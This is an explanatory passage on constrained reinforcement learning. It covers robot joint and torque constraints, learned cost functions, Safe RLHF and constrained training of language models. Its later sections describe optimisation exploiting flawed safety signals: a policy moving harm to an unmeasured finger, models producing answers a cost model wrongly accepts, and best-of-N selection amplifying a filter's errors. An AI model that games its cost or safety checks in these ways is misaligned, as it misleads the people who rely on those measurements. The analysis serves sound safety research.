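Here excess_i is the amount by which the robot breaks rule i, worst_i is a running average of the largest excess in recent batches, and p_i is the highest probability the designer allows for that rule. The simulated robot carries on after a violation, and the program only multiplies the rewards at that step and all later steps by 1 − δ.

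The four-legged robot Solo-12 should not apply more than 3 newton metres of torque at any joint. Suppose a joint applies 4 newton metres, which is 1 over the limit, the worst recent excess is 2, and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 1/2 = 12.5%, and ten such steps in a row shrink the remaining rewards to about a quarter of their value. Once the worst recent excess has fallen to 1, the same torque gives δ = 25%, so the rule becomes stricter as the robot improves.

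A violation takes away a share of future reward, so doubling all the rewards doesn't change the balance, as it would with a fixed penalty. Rewards must not be negative, or the robot would gain by losing them. Because the formula takes the maximum, a second, smaller violation at the same step adds nothing, as with a merged indicator. The program also doesn't compare the violation rate with a limit, so the designer has to measure the rate to know it.

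Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for "hard" constraints, such as knee collisions. For "soft" ones, including torque, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they tried ending all future reward at any violation, the robot learned nothing, probably because it had more than 60 constraints and always broke some at first. Setting p to 1 for every constraint also failed, even though δ still depended on the size of the violation.

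Tachyon 3 did learn with episodes that ended abruptly, but only falls and fast swings ended them, and its training began with poses close to upright. Ishihara and colleagues report that CaT failed on their task. The task is judged largely by the final pose, so CaT may have failed because a violation at the last step leaves almost no future reward to take away.

On the physical Solo-12, Chane-Sane and colleagues tested four trained policies per method, with ten attempts each at two kinds of stair climb, a slope and a platform as high as the robot's body:

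| Version | Obstacles crossed | Time with a joint over 3 newton metres |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Velocity tracking as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Walking-style rules always active | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The robot is described as satisfying the torque constraint. That is fair if a violation rate of about 1% is allowed, but not if the motor must never exceed the limit.

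The last row includes a joint-range rule similar to the one for the forefinger. It keeps the hips within 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, to make the walk look natural; a wider angle would not harm the motors. The first two versions applied this and the other style rules only on flat ground. Enforcing them everywhere cut the success rate by more than half.

### Penalties against restricted actions

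For a limit on a joint's own motion, a designer can avoid costs altogether. Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, calculate at each decision which accelerations are safe for a joint and let the policy choose only among those. If its output m lies between −1 and 1, the commanded acceleration is

a = a_min + (1 + m)/2 · (a_max − a_min)

where a_min and a_max are the ends of the safe range. Take the earlier joint at 7 degrees, moving outwards at 100 degrees per second, which had to brake at 950 to 2,000 degrees per second squared to stay within 10 degrees. An output of 1 gives the gentlest safe braking, 950, an output of −1 gives 2,000, and an output of 0 gives 1,475. Even a random policy stays within the limit.

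A joint can still be within its limits when a violation becomes unavoidable, so the method plans a complete stop for each joint. It also limits *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, because high jerk shortens the life of a joint. The method accounts for the time between decisions, unlike an existing motion library that assumes continuous control and overshot the position limit at 10 decisions per second.

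Kiemel and Kröger compared restricted actions with two penalties on a simulated arm with seven joints. The "hard" penalty sets the reward to zero at any step with a position or velocity violation. The "soft" one reduces the reward gradually once a joint passes half of its permitted position or velocity. Despite the names, both are soft constraints. The task was to move all the joints as fast as possible, and each result covers 1,000 five-second trajectories:

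| Method | 240 decisions per second: trajectories with a violation, average speed | 20 decisions per second: trajectories with a violation, average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted actions | 0.0%, 0.91 | 0.0%, 0.88 |
| Soft penalty | 8.0%, 0.51 | 1.2%, 0.44 |
| Hard penalty | 52.7%, 0.71 | 41.5%, 0.58 |

Speeds are relative to the maximum, and the best possible average was about 0.92. Restricting the actions gave the fewest violations and the fastest motion. The hard penalty probably did so badly because a joint that overshoots loses its reward for only a few steps. In the worst case, a joint went 43% beyond its position limit.

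The task favours restricted actions because it rewards joints for working at their limits, while the soft penalty begins halfway to those limits. Kiemel and Kröger didn't test a Lagrangian method or CPO, which might have done better than fixed penalties. But the zero violations don't depend on these choices, because the calculation that restricts the actions would prevent violations under any policy, as long as the arm follows its commands.

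A policy trained this way to balance a ball on a plate also worked on the physical arm, making 20 decisions per second. The method treats each joint separately, which isn't enough to prevent collisions or enforce torque limits, because there the motion of one joint affects the others.

### Moving along the constraint surface

*Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2021) introduced ATACOM, short for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold". ATACOM handles constraints that involve several joints, such as keeping a robot's hand inside the edges of a table.

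Suppose the rule is k(s) ≤ 0, where k must be a smooth function of the state. An indicator won't do, because it jumps. For a joint with equal limits on both sides, they use the square of the angle minus the square of the limit. ATACOM then adds a *slack variable* μ that measures the room left:

k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

The states and slacks that satisfy this equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*. The policy may choose any movement along the surface, and the program computes the corresponding motor command. At the limit, μ is 0, and moving past it would need a negative μ.

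Take only the upper limit of the forefinger, so that k is the angle minus 10 degrees, and suppose the policy sets the joint's speed directly. In the version that Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, analyse, the slack has its own equation of motion. A common choice is

rate of change of μ = (e^(βμ) − 1) · u_μ

where u_μ is an extra control input and β a constant. The factor in brackets shrinks to zero at the limit, so the slack can change less and less. With movements of unit length along the surface, the joint's speed is the policy's command times α/√(1 + α²), where α stands for that factor. For β = 1 this gives:

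| Room left | 3° | 1° | 0.5° | 0.1° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the commanded speed | nearly 100% | 86% | 54% | 10% |

The same share applies in both directions, so a finger 0.1 degrees from its limit can hardly move away from it either. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) correct this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by ignoring a limit when an action wouldn't bring the robot closer to it, so the finger can return at full speed. With a perfect model, the safety guarantee stays the same. They report much faster learning on several simulated robots, and sometimes better final performance.

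If the policy controls acceleration, ATACOM has to allow for momentum. The 2021 version requires k + K·k′ ≤ 0, where k′ is the rate at which k changes and K is a positive constant. With K = 0.05 seconds, a finger at 7 degrees may move outwards at up to 60 degrees per second, and one at 10 degrees may not move outwards at all. K has to be large enough for the motor to brake in time.

A computer sends commands at intervals, so the robot drifts slightly off the surface between commands. ATACOM adds a correction that pulls it back. In a simulated air-hockey task, the robot learned to hit the puck when the correction ran every 4 milliseconds or faster. When it ran only every 20 milliseconds, the correction dominated the motion and the robot learned poorly.

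The 2021 simulations assumed perfect knowledge of the robot's dynamics. The 2024 analysis proves that when this knowledge is imperfect, violations can still occur, but bounded disturbances cause only bounded violations. It also reports the first use of ATACOM to continue training a policy on a physical robot, again at air hockey. This is a harder test than those in the legged-robot studies, which trained policies only in simulation.

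### When a motor controller can clip the joint

The simplest safeguard is to clip the command, so that a request for 15 degrees becomes a request for 10. This needs no training, but the joint itself can still move past the limit. Solo-12's policy sends target angles to a controller that pulls each joint towards its target like a spring, with a stiffness of 4 newton metres per radian. A steady outside load of 1 newton metre would then hold the joint about 14 degrees away from its target. A finger with the same controller and a clipped target of 10 degrees could end up at about 24 degrees if nothing else stopped it.

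A stiffer controller would reduce the error, but Solo-12 uses a soft one to absorb impacts. With a soft controller, clipping also removes useful force. A finger at 10 degrees can push outwards against a ball only if its target lies beyond 10 degrees, even when the finger doesn't move.

Clipping works better for torque, because a motor driver can cap it directly. But a leg that needs 4 newton metres to land safely may collapse if torque is capped at 3. A policy trained with a torque constraint can learn to land with less. Learned constraints add most for rules about falls, body contact and gait timing, because no single motor command can be clipped to enforce these rules, and a designer without a good model of the contacts can't calculate a safe range of actions either.

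A designer can also combine the two. KUKA's arm controllers enforce joint speed limits by default, so Liu and colleagues put the same limits into their air-hockey simulator and trained the policy with them. For the forefinger, restricting the commanded motion would stop the motor from driving the joint past 10 degrees by itself. An indicator cost would still be useful for catches in which the ball pushes the finger past that limit, since the policy can learn to meet the ball at a different angle.

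## What if the cost function is wrong or cannot be written by hand?

The finger rule is easy to write because a simulator reports the joint's angle exactly. Nobody can write a similar formula for "don't give dangerous advice", and even when a formula can be written, it may miss the harm it is meant to detect. Ray and colleagues summarise the resulting objection to constrained reinforcement learning as "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", where the *alignment problem* is how to make an agent behave as its user intends.

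They reply in part that a program can learn costs from human data. They also argue that splitting a specification into "do"s and "don't"s should make the learning easier, because the program then searches a narrower set of possibilities.

The experiments described so far only partly support their other conjecture, that costs transfer well between tasks. Kim and colleagues reused their eleven constraints on very different robots, and Roy and colleagues reused theirs on a larger map, but both teams had to change some of the limits. The form of a constraint therefore seems to transfer better than its limit. Neither team compared a learned cost with a learned reward, as the conjecture does.

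### Harm that the cost doesn't measure

The Safety Joint cost covers only one joint, in the forefinger. Suppose that splaying either the forefinger or the ring finger causes wear, and that before the designer adds the constraint, the hand splays its forefinger for 200 steps per episode and its ring finger for 10. The cost then records 200 of the 210 harmful steps, or 95%, so a designer who checks it against recordings of the hand has good reason to trust it.

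Now the hand trains with a cost limit of 25. If the ring finger can do the same job, the policy may splay the forefinger for 25 steps and the ring finger for 185. That is still 210 harmful steps, but the cost now records only 12% of them.

In general, if c* measures the harm that matters and c is the cost the designer wrote,

J_C*(π) = J_C(π) + E[Σ (c*_t − c_t)]

The limit controls only the first term. The second depends on the policy, and it can grow during training whenever unmeasured harm increases reward. A cost that is accurate for old behaviour may therefore be inaccurate for the behaviour that training produces. A stricter limit or a better algorithm doesn't help, because both enforce the cost as written. For example, a finger that stays at 9.9 degrees but presses hard enough to damage a tendon has a cost of zero under any limit or algorithm.

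A cost can also be wrong by forbidding harmless actions. That error is easier to notice because the robot performs badly. When the cost omits a harm, the policy looks good on both reward and cost, and only a separate measurement reveals the problem. Keeping the cost apart from the reward makes the omission simpler to fix, since the designer can add a second cost for the ring finger with its own limit.

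### Inferring a rule from demonstrations

People can often follow a rule that they can't write down. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) infers a cost function from recordings of an expert. It assumes that the expert maximises a known reward while keeping the average total of one unknown cost under a limit. Under these assumptions, if the expert passes up reward that was easy to get, the constraint must be the reason. The reward has to be known because the recordings alone don't show whether a driver keeps her distance to obey a rule or because she prefers it.

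Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Train a policy that earns as much reward as possible within the limit, using the current cost function, and add it to a collection.
2. Change the cost function to raise the cost of the policies in the collection, while keeping the expert's average cost within the limit.

Each round rules out another way of earning more than the expert did. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version ends with a policy that behaves exactly like the expert if there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns the same return. The practical version simplifies the second step and loses this guarantee.

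In tests on six simulated tasks with a known constraint, the method's learned cost had a mean squared error between 0.02 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 to 0.41 for two older methods. On one task with the HalfCheetah robot, however, an older method matched the expert's behaviour more closely even though its cost was much less accurate. The results varied widely between runs, but they illustrate that a method can copy behaviour more closely while recovering the rule behind it less accurately.

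The method also learned a cost from about 100 recorded trajectories of cars on German highways. The learned cost requires a gap of about 60 to 80 metres to the car in front at 20 metres per second, and 125 to 150 metres near 40 metres per second. These gaps are plausible, but nobody knows the drivers' true constraint, so the error can't be measured.

### Why many costs fit the same demonstrations

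The proof of the theorem contains an instructive example. It uses a cost that is just the reward on a different scale:

c(s, a) = β · r(s, a) / J_R(expert)

where β is the cost limit. The expert's total cost is then exactly β, and any policy that earns more reward than the expert exceeds the limit. Take the earlier example with three policies and a limit of 25, and suppose the expert demonstrates the 700-reward policy:

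| Reward | Cost under the real rule | Cost under the rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 60 | 28.6 |
| 700 | 20 | 25 |
| 500 | 0 | 17.9 |

Both costs exclude the first policy and make the second the best of the three, so we can't tell from the demonstrations which one is right. But the rescaled reward only forbids doing better than the expert. It has nothing to do with safety and would be useless in a new task. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations don't determine the constraint uniquely, although the costs they learned resembled the true ones.

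Recordings also can't show whether an action is forbidden if the expert had no reason to take it. If splaying the finger beyond 8 degrees never helps with a catch, the same recordings fit a limit of 8, 10 or 15 degrees. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given imperfect demonstrations, their method would find constraints that make those demonstrations optimal. A robot could then learn never to reach left from an operator who is clumsy on that side.

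The designer also has to assume a value for β, the amount of violation that the expert tolerates, because the method doesn't learn it. Gaurav and colleagues fix β in advance, because multiplying the cost and the limit by the same number changes nothing. That is true if the cost can take any value, but their network's output always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert's finger is beyond 10 degrees at 10 steps per episode, without discounting. With β = 10, a cost of 1 at each of those steps fits the recordings. With β = 5, the cost at those steps has to average 0.5. With β = 25, the program can also treat 15 harmless steps per episode as violations. When Gaurav and colleagues raised β from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 in two small grid worlds, the learned cost was high in more places and further from the truth.

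### Safe RLHF

Comparing two behaviours is often easier than demonstrating the right one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* learns a cost from such comparisons, then trains a policy with PPO-Lagrangian to keep the learned cost at or below zero.

The best-known use of this idea is in language models. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then trains the language model to earn a high reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) added a cost model and a constraint, and believed they were the first to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, so an episode has a single step.

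Crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compared answers to the same prompt, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For example, if the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal is less helpful but safer than an answer that complies.

The cost model gives each answer y a number C(y), and training fits it to the comparisons through

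P(y₁ is judged more harmful than y₂) = σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Comparisons alone fix only the differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit them equally well. The safety labels supply the missing zero point:

P(y is labelled unsafe) = σ(C(y))

Harmful answers should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. If two answers have costs of 2 and −1, the cost model predicts a 95% probability that people will judge the first more harmful. It gives the first an 88% chance of an "unsafe" label and the second a 27% chance. During training, a Lagrange multiplier sets how much the cost counts against the reward for helpfulness.

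Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model by current standards. In each of three rounds, they collected and labelled new answers from the current model, then trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still led to harmful answers (*red-teaming*).

According to the crowdworkers, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The final model didn't achieve this merely by refusing, since human evaluators rated it 364 points higher than the original for helpfulness, as well as 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

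They also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged their results worse than those from the adaptive multiplier. A finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have narrowed the difference.

The labelling results modestly support the conjecture about "do"s and "don't"s. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give a single overall preference. They still disagreed about safety in a third of cases, so part of the cost model's error comes from differences in their standards.

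### Averaging a cost that can be negative

Dai and colleagues first state the constraint as C(y) ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. They considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average over prompts and answers instead:

E[C(y)] ≤ −d

where a larger d makes the constraint stricter. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many other methods make the same change.

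If the cost were an indicator, its average would be the share of harmful answers. When the cost can be negative, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 20 average −0.7, which satisfies the constraint when d = 0. Mildly harmful answers are even easier to offset. If each harmful answer has a cost of 0.1 and each harmless one has a cost of −3, the average stays below zero until about 97% of answers are harmful.

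A positive d does restrict the share p of harmful answers, though loosely. If no answer costs less than −M, the average is at least −M(1 − p), and so

p ≤ 1 − d/M

With M = 3 and d = 2, the constraint allows up to a third of the answers to be harmful. It therefore doesn't guarantee the 2.45% rate measured in the experiment.

Like a dense cost for a robot, the real-valued cost separates a very harmful answer from a slightly harmful one. Harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with the output of an ordinary safety classifier.

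### Limits on the share of bad answers

Some later methods return to indicators. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) gives each rule an indicator cost and a target rate, as Roy and colleagues did for video games. Its base algorithm, GRPO, is popular for language models because it needs no critic. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and *standardises* their rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

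Standardising the combined score within a group of answers can weaken a constraint's influence. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 breaks the rule, so the cost has a standard deviation of 0.24, while the reward has one of 2. If the program combines the two with equal weights and then standardises the result, the cost has only 12% as much influence as the reward. Girgis and colleagues standardise each signal before combining them, so each has the influence its weight implies. They report better compliance at equal or better performance in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task. A group in which no answer breaks the rule still provides no information about the rule.

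Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a similar limit when a model learns a new task from examples, which can weaken its earlier safety training. For each of 5,000 safe answers, they measure how much less likely the answer has become, on a logarithmic scale. At most 5% of the answers may lose more than 0.1. Because an indicator of this loss has no useful gradient here, they replace it with

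max(1 + 10(loss − 0.1), 0)

An answer that has lost nothing counts as zero violations, one that has lost 0.05 counts as half a violation, and one that has lost 0.2 counts as two. This number is never smaller than the indicator, so keeping its average below 5% also keeps the true share of violations below 5%. The reported results are better than those of seven other defences, even when half of the new training examples were harmful. But the constraint covers only the 5,000 stored answers, so a model could preserve all of them and still respond badly to a different prompt.

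Constrained training is also used for *agents*, language models that take a series of actions. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), an agent makes clinical decisions under one cost for safety and another for the expense of diagnosis. The developers cap the safety multiplier at 6 because failing to escalate an urgent case is so serious that the multiplier would otherwise grow large and destabilise training. They acknowledge that the cap gives no hard guarantee and report the resulting safety levels directly. Once the multiplier reaches 6, the constraint works like a fixed penalty, and the agent can stay over its safety limit if the violations bring enough reward.

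### Does a learned cost hold up under optimisation?

A model trained against a learned cost can learn to give answers that the cost model wrongly accepts, much as the robot hand switched to its ring finger. Safe RLHF addresses this by training a new cost model on fresh answers in each round. The first cost model gave the correct sign to 95.6% of test answers, the second to 84.5% and the third to 85.9%. The test data changed between rounds and came to include red-team prompts, so the drop doesn't prove that optimisation exploited the model. The reported harmful rate of 2.45% is credible because it rests on labels from people, as a cost model that gets the sign wrong for about one answer in seven can't confirm a rate that low.

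Statistical tests solve only part of this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a final test of whether the trained model meets its cost constraint with high confidence. This guards against a sample of answers that happens to look safer than the model's answers usually are. But if the cost model misjudges a type of answer, testing more samples will repeat the error.

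An outside judge is a better check. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) used prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests not used in training, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the answers. Models trained with extra weight on the highest costs won more comparisons against Safe RLHF than they lost, which suggests that constraining only the average leaves some avoidable harm.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) measured how errors in a learned safety signal grow with optimisation. Without training a model, the researchers sampled up to 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts, discarded those that a safety filter rejected, and chose the remaining answer with the highest reward. A separate classifier then judged whether the chosen answer was harmful.

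With one sample per prompt, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were harmful. With 256 samples and a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, the figure was 13.4%. With a different reward model and the same answers and filter, it was 6.8%. The filter made the same mistakes in both cases, so the difference came from how highly each reward model scored the harmful answers that passed.

In one simulated example, the filter wrongly accepts 1% of all candidates and correctly accepts 39%. The reward scores of the harmful candidates vary much more, so the highest scores belong to them. The chosen candidate is harmful in 2.3% of cases when one sample is drawn and in 99.96% when 8,192 are drawn. A filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the safety of answers selected from many samples.

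These figures are only indirect evidence about constrained training, which adjusts the model itself over many updates. Wachi and colleagues suspect that methods that steer towards high scores could amplify a filter's errors more than choosing among finished answers does, but they didn't test this. They tested a selection rule that limits how strongly the reward can favour any answer. It reduced the amplification with the first reward model, but with the second it produced more harmful answers than taking the highest-scoring answer (8.7% against 6.8%), because the rule can't identify harmful answers that the filter has let through.
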